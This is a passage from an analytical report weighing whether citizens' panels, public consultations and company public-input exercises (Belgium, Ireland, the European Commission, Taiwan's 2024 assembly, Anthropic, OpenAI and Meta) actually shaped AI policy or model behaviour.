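Petit and Oleart (2026) are more critical of the panel. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that it built support for policies that the EU and large technology companies already favoured. The organisers asked how AI should develop, which left little room to ask whether it should. The organisers also stressed that Europe was lagging behind, and most of the speakers they invited were positive about AI. Petit and Oleart attended every session but could follow only the French-speaking small groups.

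The members did become more favourable to AI. On a five-point scale, their average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The fall is strange because their report warns that AI will change the jobs of 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs. They may have come to think that new jobs would replace the old ones, or absorbed the speakers' optimism.

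However, the members also called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy, suggested exploring a universal basic income and asked for tougher rules on deepfakes than EU lawmakers had just agreed. If the panel was designed only to endorse existing policy, it partly failed. The charge of citizenwashing is more convincing about how officials used the report than about what the citizens wrote. Petit and Oleart can't show that the framing produced the call for investment, because there was no similar panel with a different framing to compare.

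The panel had little chance of influencing policy through public debate either. Its members complained in their report that the Belgian media had shown little interest, and the organisers admitted that very few journalists had accepted their invitations. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) reports that few journalists were at the handover too, and notes that the People's Panel in Britain had also failed to get the coverage it wanted.

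### The Irish jury on AI in health care

IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened the Irish jury without a government commission. The jury's 24 members met from September to December 2024 to advise on AI in health care, and published 25 recommendations in February 2025. The main one, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, was to create a statutory regulator that would license users of AI in health care, set standards and impose penalties. A separate commissioner would handle complaints and inform the public.

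RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* reports some of the jurors' other views. They supported the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision. They thought patients should know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, be able to choose care without it. They accepted that the health system could use people's data to train AI by default, provided it told people clearly and let them opt out.

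These requests are fairly specific, but nobody in government had promised to answer them. The jury wrote an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise, and IPPOSI's chair called for work on a national strategy to begin immediately. The timing was also unlucky, because a new coalition had agreed its programme for government in January, a month before the jury reported. The jury's best connection to the health service was probably Richard Greene, the service's chief clinical information officer, who sat on the jury's oversight panel and welcomed the emphasis on human care.

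The EU's AI Act obliged every member state to name authorities to enforce it. In March 2025 the Irish government decided to share the work among existing bodies, including the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which already supervised medical devices. Patients therefore gained some of the oversight that the jury wanted, but without the dedicated regulator or the commissioner. This oversight came from EU law, and nothing connects it to the jury.

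The opt-out matches the jury's advice more closely, and it is even clearer that the jury did not influence it. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025, lets researchers and companies use health records for purposes that include training AI, unless the patient opts out. The European Parliament had approved the agreed text in April 2024, five months before the jury first met. Because the regulation came into force a month after the jury's report, someone who compared only the two texts might have wrongly credited the jurors with the opt-out.

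### The European Commission's own panels

The European Commission has run citizens' panels since late 2022, each with about 150 people from across the EU. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2023) describes them as a follow-up to the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large public consultation in 2021–22, and says the Commission wanted them to become a regular part of policymaking. These panels have an advantage over the Belgian and Irish ones because the Commission writes the first draft of EU laws and can put a panel's recommendation straight into it.

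The second of these panels met between February and April 2023 to discuss virtual worlds, shared three-dimensional spaces that companies were then promoting as the "metaverse". The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart object that the question assumed the EU should develop them. They also report that Missions Publiques, which helped to run the panel, had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology.

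They report that organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view, and that an improv theatre troupe gave comic answers to members' questions alongside the experts' answers. At the last session, a member was still asking what the metaverse was. The panel made 23 recommendations, more than a quarter of them on research, innovation and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation.

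The Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds in July 2023, less than three months after the panel finished. It had been holding workshops on the subject, mostly with companies and academics, since 2021. Petit and Oleart found that the strategy acknowledged the panel but kept its input largely separate, citing recommendations mainly where they supported the Commission's argument. This suggests that most of the agreement between the panel and the strategy came from views the Commission already held.

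The panel may have had some influence on the strategy's softer measures. The Commission promised to promote guiding principles for virtual worlds, which the panel had worked on at length, and to produce a "toolbox" to help the public understand them. Both measures cost little and were uncontroversial. The Commission also held an online feedback event in February 2024, where members could ask what had happened to their work. Most panels on AI have not had that opportunity.

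A later panel, on democratic resilience, produced the 23 recommendations that the Commission said would inform its work. AI was only one of its topics, along with social media, media literacy, inequality and preparation for crises. The Brussels Times reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president who received the recommendations, said they "reinforce our commitment" to democratic trust and safer online spaces. Her statement doesn't show that they changed policy. The Commission had already presented its main framework, so any match with it shows agreement at most, not influence. The recommendations may still influence later proposals, but it is too early to tell.

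### How governments treated open comments

Governments more often ask for the public's views on AI through open calls for comments. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three of these calls and concluded that none of the governments had been responsive.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Openly released AI models | National roadmap for AI |
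| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Result | Interim response in January 2024 | Report in July 2024 | Final roadmap on 12 February 2024 |

Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the roadmap. But the final version came out only six days after the consultation closed. It kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

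The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether companies should be free to publish model weights, the files that let anybody run and modify a model. Its notice had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured openness. In its report, the agency then recommended monitoring the risks without restricting the release of weights for now. Many commenters had wanted this, but so had technology companies and many researchers, and the agency did not show how the commenters had affected its conclusion.

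Australia made more of an effort, holding 12 meetings as well as taking written comments. Its interim response linked particular submissions to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on "guardrails", the government's term for safety requirements. Aaronson and Moreno accept that officials explained how comments had led to the group, so their verdict that Australia was unresponsive seems too severe. It would be fairer to say that the comments influenced a first step. The group ended in September 2024, the same month the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead.

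Aaronson and Moreno also criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded. That is a poor test, because 1% of Australians would be more than 250,000 people, and no ministry could properly read that many submissions. Who responded matters more, and in Colombia only one of the 73 responses was classed as coming from an individual. A citizens' panel of 60 would have been smaller but much more representative of the population.

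The comparison gives little reason to think officials pay more attention to a panel because it is more representative. The Australian government's response to its open consultation was more specific than any response the Belgian panel received. The Australian department was also developing the policy it had asked about, whereas Belgium's foreign ministry could only pass on the panel's report.

### Which features go with a traceable effect

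| Panel | Who commissioned it | Was the decision open? | Published response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO juries, 2019 | The regulator writing the guidance | Yes | Used the findings and credited the public | Influence |
| Virtual worlds, 2023 | The Commission, which was writing the strategy | Partly | Cited some recommendations; feedback event | Mostly congruence, perhaps slight influence |
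| Belgium, 2024 | A foreign ministry | Not the AI Act; the strategic agenda briefly | Thanks and general promises | Congruence on investment, no trace on deepfakes |
| Ireland, 2024–25 | A patient and industry platform | Partly | None promised | Congruence on the opt-out, no trace on the regulator |
| Democratic resilience | The Commission | Not the main framework; later proposals perhaps | Will "inform" its work | Too early |

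The ICO juries differed from the others in several ways. The commissioning body was going to write the document itself and had not started drafting. It asked a narrow question that jurors could answer by voting, and the officials who had helped develop the juries could use the result directly. The Commission had the same control over its text in 2023, but it asked a much broader question and had already spent two years developing the policy with industry. Control over the document therefore doesn't seem to be enough unless the decision is still open.

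The ICO's task was also politically easy. The juries' advice cost the regulator nothing, fitted the law it already enforced and mostly pleased companies, whose representatives at the round tables called the jurors' demands fairly modest. The case matches the pattern in Spain, where councils were most likely to carry out proposals that were cheap and already had official support. It doesn't show that a regulator would follow a jury that asked it to do something expensive or confront a powerful company.

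Influence is also easier to see in some institutions than in others. Regulators often explain in their guidance where an idea came from, while ministers negotiating a European text seldom do. A Belgian diplomat may have read the section on deepfakes and argued for its proposals in a closed meeting, so "no trace" means only that no public evidence links the recommendation to a decision.

Four of these panels are old enough to judge, and one clearly influenced an official document. The four are not a random sample, because panels that published good records in English are easier to find. Other candidates exist, notably the assembly that preceded Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertising. Even with a random sample of four, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. None of the five panels advised on a decision about a particular frontier model. With so few cases, nobody can say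 whether the ICO juries had influence mainly because of timing, a narrow question or the commissioning body's own interest.

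## Taiwan's 2024 assembly and the law on fraudulent advertising

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, claims more for citizen deliberation on AI than anyone has claimed for the European panels. Scammers were using AI to put famous people's faces into online advertisements for fake investments. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs convened about 450 people online to discuss AI and the trustworthiness of information. Tang later said that "we translated those ideas into law" and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Tang has also called the problem "all but solved in Taiwan".

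The Ministry of Digital Affairs claims less influence for the assembly than Tang does. Its report on the event, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, says only that the results "correspond" to an anti-fraud bill the Cabinet had recently proposed. One heading, "Advocating for Legislation based on Public Feedback", comes closer to Tang's version, but the text under it does not identify any clause that participants changed.

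### An afternoon online

The event was a deliberative poll, though the ministry calls it an assembly. Officials sent 200,000 text messages at random from 111, the government's official texting number, and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. A team from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, working with Stanford University, then selected people to match the population on sex, age and region. On 23 March, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of digital workers, some of whom the organisers recruited through technology and media companies instead of by lot.

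Participants received a handbook reviewed by seven experts and watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each. In the small groups, Stanford's software shared out speaking time and prompted quiet people to talk. The groups then put questions to a panel of experts. All this took one afternoon, which is short even for a deliberative poll.

The participants were much better educated than the public. About 88% had a college degree, and the organisers weighted the results for sex, age and region but not for education. They had aimed for a sample in which 54% needed a computer or the internet for work, as in the Taiwanese workforce, but the figure was 93%. The poll therefore included few people who rarely use computers, and some such people may be easier to fool with a fake advertisement.

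The organisers set four topics, all about "information integrity", which means roughly that information is accurate and comes from its apparent source:

1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more, or should the government supervise them more?
2. How should platforms use AI to help people analyse new threats to information integrity?
3. How should platforms use AI to help users maintain information integrity?
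4. How should platforms use AI to raise standards of information integrity?

Participants rated 17 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion, and the ministry counted a score of 6 or more as agreement. It published only the final percentages and the changes, so the pre-discussion figures below are calculated from those.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
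| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone fixes them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |
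| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Agreement fell on 14 of the 17 proposals, usually by a few points, but by 27.5 points on the proposal to disclose algorithms. Participants may have learned that scammers could use the published details to evade detection, though the ministry gives no reason for the drop. Participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose only from 3.5 correct answers to 4.0, and there was no comparison group.

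The survey answers on responsibility are less informative than they look, because participants did not have to choose between platforms and the government, a choice they had been asked to make under the first topic. At least 71% must have agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that the government should.

### Where the three ideas came from

Tang says that three ideas passed the participants' final vote, with more than 85% happy with the package and the other 15% able to live with it. In Tang's usual account, the first was that advertisers should have to sign their advertisements digitally, using a signature from an approved authority that proves who they are. The second was that a platform running an unsigned scam advertisement should pay the victim's losses, and the third was that the government should slow traffic to platforms that ignored the rules.

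The ministry's survey results don't include a vote on any such package. None of the 17 proposals concerned signed advertisements, compensation for victims or slower traffic. Several proposals got about 85% agreement, but the rest included people who opposed them, so those figures cannot show that everyone else could accept the result.

The ideas may still have come up in the small groups. According to the ministry's summary, participants leaned towards giving every user a unique anonymous digital ID. Like a signature, the ID would tie an account to one real person, but it would hide the person's name. A signed advertisement is useful because it reveals who placed it. Some groups asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. Compensation and slower traffic are possible answers. Stanford's software transcribed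 the discussions, so the transcripts could show whether participants proposed these answers or only asked the questions.

One piece of evidence from the time supports Tang's account. Four days after the event, Tang told visiting Stanford students that participants broadly favoured digital signatures for advertisers and more oversight of large platforms, according to the transcript on archive.tw, which publishes records of Tang's conversations. Tang also described the ministry's measures as "partly drawn from their consensus". This is better evidence than a speech given a year or two later, although Tang was already promoting digital signatures when speaking to the students.

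An earlier stage of public involvement could also have supplied the ideas. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* mentions workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023, but its summary of them covers jobs, industry and AI regulation in general, not advertising. The ministry's report presents the 200,000 text messages as a way to recruit participants. If people also sent suggestions in their replies, those suggestions came from an open call, and the deliberation could at most have selected and refined them.

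### What the government had planned before the assembly

The government had been working on online fraud for almost two years when the assembly met.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The Cabinet adopts an anti-fraud strategy, which it updates in May 2023 |
| June 2023 | An amended securities law with new rules on investment advertising takes effect |
| 29 February 2024 | The digital ministry holds a press conference on amending the Electronic Signatures Act |
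| 23 March | The assembly meets |
| 30 April | The legislature passes the signature amendments |
| 9 May | The Cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill |
| 12 July | The legislature passes the anti-fraud bill |
| 31 July | The anti-fraud law takes effect |

The first entry comes from the Ministry of Justice, and the press conference appears in *新聞參考資料*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' list of press materials. *Bill passes making e-signatures equal to those on paper* (Shan, 2024) and *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (Chung, 2024) report the two votes. Tang calls the amended Electronic Signatures Act the Digital Signature Act.

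The signature amendments predate the assembly, so its participants could hardly have originated them. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that in early March Tang was already urging the legislature to pass them quickly to make impersonation harder. Tang told the Stanford students that the bill was before the legislature and that all three parties seemed to support it, differing mainly over how soon government bodies should have to adopt digital signatures.

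Officials also seem to have been working on much of the anti-fraud law before the assembly. In the same conversation, Tang said that the ministry would require digital signatures from all advertisers, and that platforms' liability for victims' losses already applied to investment schemes. The ministry wanted to extend that liability to other cases. Tang explained how the planned act's definition of an advertising platform excluded Wikipedia and PTT, a Taiwanese online forum. Officials could have settled all this in the four days after the assembly, but they much more likely started earlier.

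The bill that the Cabinet approved 47 days after the assembly covered much more than AI. According to the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures* (2024), it would require large platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, verify and disclose who their advertisers were, and remove fraudulent advertisements. Platforms that failed to comply could face heavy fines and even the suspension of their services. The Taipei Times (2024) adds that people guilty of severe fraud would face three to ten years in prison.

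Another clause required advertisements to disclose when they contained deepfakes or other AI-generated images of people. If the assembly influenced any clause, it was probably this one, because participants had discussed labels for AI content and strongly supported them, and the ministry's report singles the clause out. But large platforms had already promised in February 2024 to act against deceptive AI content in elections, so labelling was a familiar idea. A draft of the bill dated before 23 March would show whether the clause was already there. Without one, nobody outside the government can identify a clause that the assembly changed.

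The law's widest requirement, verification of all advertisers, also has a plausible explanation that does not involve the assembly. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), draws on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and Meta asked for more time. Meta failed to satisfy regulators over the following months, so in 2024 they demanded that it verify all advertisers.

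### Whether the assembly helped to pass the law

Tang's suggestion that the assembly helped politically may be better supported. No party held a majority in the legislature, and Tang says the ministry could show legislators a comprehensive set of measures, which they then passed. A government can use a panel this way even if it wrote every measure itself, much as Irish politicians used theirs before the abortion referendum.

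By Tang's own account, all the parties already agreed on the signature amendments, so the assembly had little opposition to overcome. It could have mattered more for the anti-fraud bill. In an article that summer, Lo, a professor of financial law, described turmoil in the legislature since May and hoped that legislators would finish reviewing the bill as soon as possible. They finished in July, but fraud was costing many voters money, so every party had a reason to support the bill even without an assembly. Speeches or interviews in which legislators cited the participants would strengthen the case that the assembly had influence.

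Even if the assembly helped in this way, deliberation may have added little. About 90% of participants already wanted heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI damaged information integrity before the discussions, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The minister could have made much the same argument from an ordinary opinion poll, though a legislator might reasonably give more weight to people who had heard the objections.

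Tang also understates how long it took to regulate the advertisements by law, saying it happened "only two months" after the assembly. The signature amendments passed in 38 days, but the anti-fraud law took 111 days, almost four months. That is still very quick for a law of this size, partly because the work had started long before.

### What the 94% figure counts

The figure of 94% comes from the digital ministry, which told Reuters in late 2025 that stricter regulations had cut advertisements for investment scams by 96% over the previous year, and advertisements impersonating people by 94%. Tang sometimes describes the second figure as a fall in "deepfake investment scams", but scammers can also impersonate someone with an ordinary photograph. The ministry's categories don't show how many of the advertisements used AI.

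The Ministry of Digital Affairs has scanned advertising platforms for scams since December 2023. Its *United Against Fraud* (2026) compares the worst week of 2024 with an average week in June 2026. If the ministry calculated the earlier figures in the same way, they probably overstate the fall. The worst week for impersonation had 38,139 advertisements. If a typical week had 10,000, a return to normal would by itself have counted as a 74% reduction.

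Other official counts give very different results.

| What officials counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation advertisements in the ministry's scans, per week | 38,139 (worst week of 2024) | About 670 (June 2026) | −98% |
| High-risk financial advertisements in the ministry's scans, per week | 77,484 (worst week of 2024) | About 388 (June 2026) | −99% |
| Scam advertisements Meta and Google removed, according to police | About 48,000 (April–June 2024) | 26,492 (April–June 2025) | −45% |
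| Scams on Meta and Google recorded by the financial regulator | About 21,800 (January–May 2024) | 23,330 (January–May 2025) | +7% |

The police figures come from the Taipei Times (2024, 2025), and the regulator's from 陳 (2025). The counts measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Removals can stay high while scams decline if the police search harder, and reports can rise because people have learned to recognise scams. But depending on the measure, the result can be a fall of 98% or a small increase.

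The problem is also somewhat further from solved than Tang suggests. Between September 2024 and July 2026, the ministry's public reporting site received 1.1 million reports, and officials confirmed 542,082 of them as fraudulent. The ministry still asks platforms to remove an average of more than 20,000 items a month. These items include fraud other than advertisements, so fake celebrity endorsements may still have fallen sharply.

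### Why scam advertisements fell

The decline in scam advertisements is probably real, and the law very likely contributed to it. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, according to documents Reuters reviewed. Meta's staff calculated that fines could exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to verify advertisers before the deadlines. When a reporter later tested how easily a scammer could buy advertisements on Meta, the reporter could not advertise in Taiwan or Singapore because both require verification, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

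Meta's own tests, however, found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in those countries by at most 29%. A 29% cut would leave 71 of every 100 scam advertisements, and other causes would have to remove 65 of those to produce the total fall of 94%. The comparison is rough, since the effect of verification may have grown as scammers gave up on Taiwan, but it suggests that the signed-advertisement idea, which Tang presents as central, explains only part of the fall.

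The ministry has credited other measures. In June 2025 it said that scanning with AI had cut fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). It also opened a reporting address for public figures in late May 2024 and the site for the general public that September. Google had introduced identity checks for investment advertisements on its platform in Taiwan, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Some of these measures depend on the anti-fraud law, which requires platforms to remove scams that officials find, so the law as a whole may have had a much larger effect than its verification rule alone.

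The timing also makes it hard to separate these causes. The law took effect in July 2024, but in late November the ministry was still promising to introduce real-name rules for online advertisements, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Any fall before then must have had other causes, which may include platforms preparing for the rules. Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) reports that scam calls and texts also fell by 37% in 2025. Checks on advertisers cannot directly explain that fall, though the same law also put duties on telecoms companies.

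The Meta documents also report that when Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often in other countries, so some of the harm moved abroad. In Japan, staff repeatedly searched Meta's public advertisement library for the words and celebrity names that users looked up there, and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the problem look smaller to regulators than it was. Meta later used the tactic in several other markets, though the documents do not show that it did so in Taiwan. A government that measures scams by searching a platform should still allow for the possibility.

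### Which links have evidence behind them

The beginning and end of Tang's account are well documented. A large group of citizens deliberated, two laws passed within four months, and scam advertisements in Taiwan then fell, partly because of the anti-fraud law. The evidence for the steps in between is weaker. Tang's remarks are the main evidence that participants agreed on the measures Tang attributes to them, and there is no direct evidence that officials changed the bill as a result. The timing makes it very unlikely that the assembly was the source of the signature amendments. The assembly could still have influenced details of the anti-fraud law, such as the disclosure of deepfakes, and legislators' willingness to pass it.

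The ministry had convened the assembly mainly to advise on standards for evaluating AI systems, and it made some documented use of the results for that purpose. On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the event, officials discussed participants' views with international technology companies. The companies were positive about letting the government's AI evaluation centre, which had opened in December 2023, test the language models they were developing. They also described tools for detecting and labelling AI content that they already had or were about to introduce. The participants had helped set the meeting's agenda, but the meeting placed no binding obligation on the companies.

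## What AI companies did with public input

Companies write many of the rules that their AI models follow, and they can change those rules without waiting for legislation. A company that asked the public how its chatbot should behave could train the answers into its next model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked about a thousand people or more such questions. Meta's participants discussed the questions with one another, while the other two companies collected votes and rankings from people working alone, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI held a mini-public in the usual sense.

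### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could supply the principles for training a chatbot. They used Anthropic's constitutional AI method, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles (the constitution) and training favours the answers that fit better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers screened out anyone who had never read or talked about generative AI.

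Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account could now make such a report, so whether it should is a real question.

The researchers chose among the 275 statements by sorting participants into two groups according to how they had voted, then multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, while one supported by 86% of both groups would score 0.74. Only the second would meet the 0.723 cut-off for the constitution, even though the first would have slightly more support overall if the larger group contained two-thirds of the participants.

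*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The scoring stops a large group from outvoting a small one with different views, but it does not protect a minority of 14% spread evenly across both groups.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap, since lay judgement is supposed to be most useful for trade-offs between values.

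The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It also declined to answer political questions more often.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful, but on harmlessness they slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. The gap was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. It was barely statistically significant, and the paper labels the measure inconsistently. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

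The public's model was a research model, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. However, in the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic credited this research with one new principle in Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights. The earlier constitution had discouraged discrimination without focusing specifically on accessibility, so the addition is good evidence that the participants influenced a released model, though only on one point. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with a much longer document written mainly by its own staff, and the principle may no longer have a separate effect.

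### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the document (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025)). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. OpenAI had selected requests on which reasonable people might disagree. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choice.

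OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not have to read, and compared the model's rankings with theirs. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document, which may have inflated the agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

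Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces some of the outcomes.

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits the traits of a person or group to manipulate them | Clarified an existing rule |
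| Political content tailored to particular people | More of it | Declined | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's intentions, but needs more research and safeguards |

The adopted change made little difference to the rules, since the old wording already allowed general persuasive content. But OpenAI told the public what it had turned down and why, which is more than the Belgian panel got from the European Union. OpenAI admits that it never checked with participants whether its proposals reflected what they meant. Its explanation would have been more convincing if they had seen the proposals first.

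The refusal on tailored political content also shows what the exercise lost by leaving out discussion. Participants judged answers one at a time, and a single message written to persuade one voter can look harmless. The danger comes from sending a different message to each of several million voters. A witness could have explained this to a panel in a few minutes, and the members might then have agreed with OpenAI or proposed a limit it had not considered.

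OpenAI returned to the same participants' responses in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests in *CoVal*. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that the researchers supplied. On a question about universal basic income, for instance, some wanted a balanced summary and others wanted the model to take a side. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, so it tends to drop minority views.

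The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project. When two answers scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. OpenAI released the data as a research tool and stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not its own. The project may help others study disagreement, but it did not commit OpenAI to changing a model.

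### Meta's deliberative polls

Meta hired Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run deliberative polls, which Meta calls Community Forums. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, software moderated the small groups, and experts answered questions that the groups had agreed on. Participants rated 38 proposals before and after the discussions. Another 1,108 people completed the surveys without taking part. They served as a comparison group, which the Belgian and Swiss panels lacked.

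Participants became more favourable to AI in all four countries.

| Country | Participants | AI has a positive impact: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants became more critical of chatbots in some ways and less critical in others. The statement that gained the most support was that chatbots repeat biases in their training data, while fewer people than before thought chatbots would stop students thinking critically. The share who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so the forum seems to have introduced some people to the product.

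Chang and colleagues describe the samples as highly representative and say the results apply to each country's population. That seems too strong, because the participants came from a polling company's volunteer panels and had said they were interested in taking part. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas a Pew survey in February 2024 found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap, and weighting by age, gender and education would not remove it.

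Meta's claims about what it did with the results are modest and hard to check. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the forum guided features that tell users when and how AI is involved, such as notifications, and informed its strategy on what chatbots remember about people. Participants had supported the use of personal information if users knew about it. But OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, two months before Stanford published the forum's results, so Meta had a strong commercial reason to offer something similar anyway. The clearest product change that Meta attributes to any of its forums is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds. Meta says an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in its addition.

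When Meta released the 2023 results, its governance director promised a similar forum in more countries (Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). That forum took place in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants liked AI agents that remember past conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues, especially if users have control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* links these findings to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence", AI tailored to each individual. It names no product that changed, so it shows at most that participants' preferences agreed with those plans.

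After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and Stanford planned calls with past participants to tell them what had happened (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Both were sensible responses to criticism, but Meta's account of the forum, updated in March 2026, still lists what participants thought but not what the company did about it.

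### The forum for six companies

In November 2025, Stanford ran a joint forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents that can act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about their use in medicine and finance. They became more open to agents in those fields if the agent protected privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess.

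Requiring approval is a real safety measure because it can stop an agent from doing something irreversible by mistake. But it was already familiar, and the companies had their own reasons to adopt it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. She was describing agreement between the results and Cohere's existing priorities. Neither her statement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names a product change.

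Meta held a separate forum on wearable devices with 550 people that month, and one of its questions was who should decide the rules for the technology (Meta). Stanford announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, were not among the six companies that took part in 2025.

### Who chose the questions and kept the veto

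| Exercise | People | Discussion? | Change credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | No, votes on statements | A disability principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | No, rankings of answers | Clearer wording on political content |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | Yes | Notifications about AI, by Meta's account |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 | Yes | None named |
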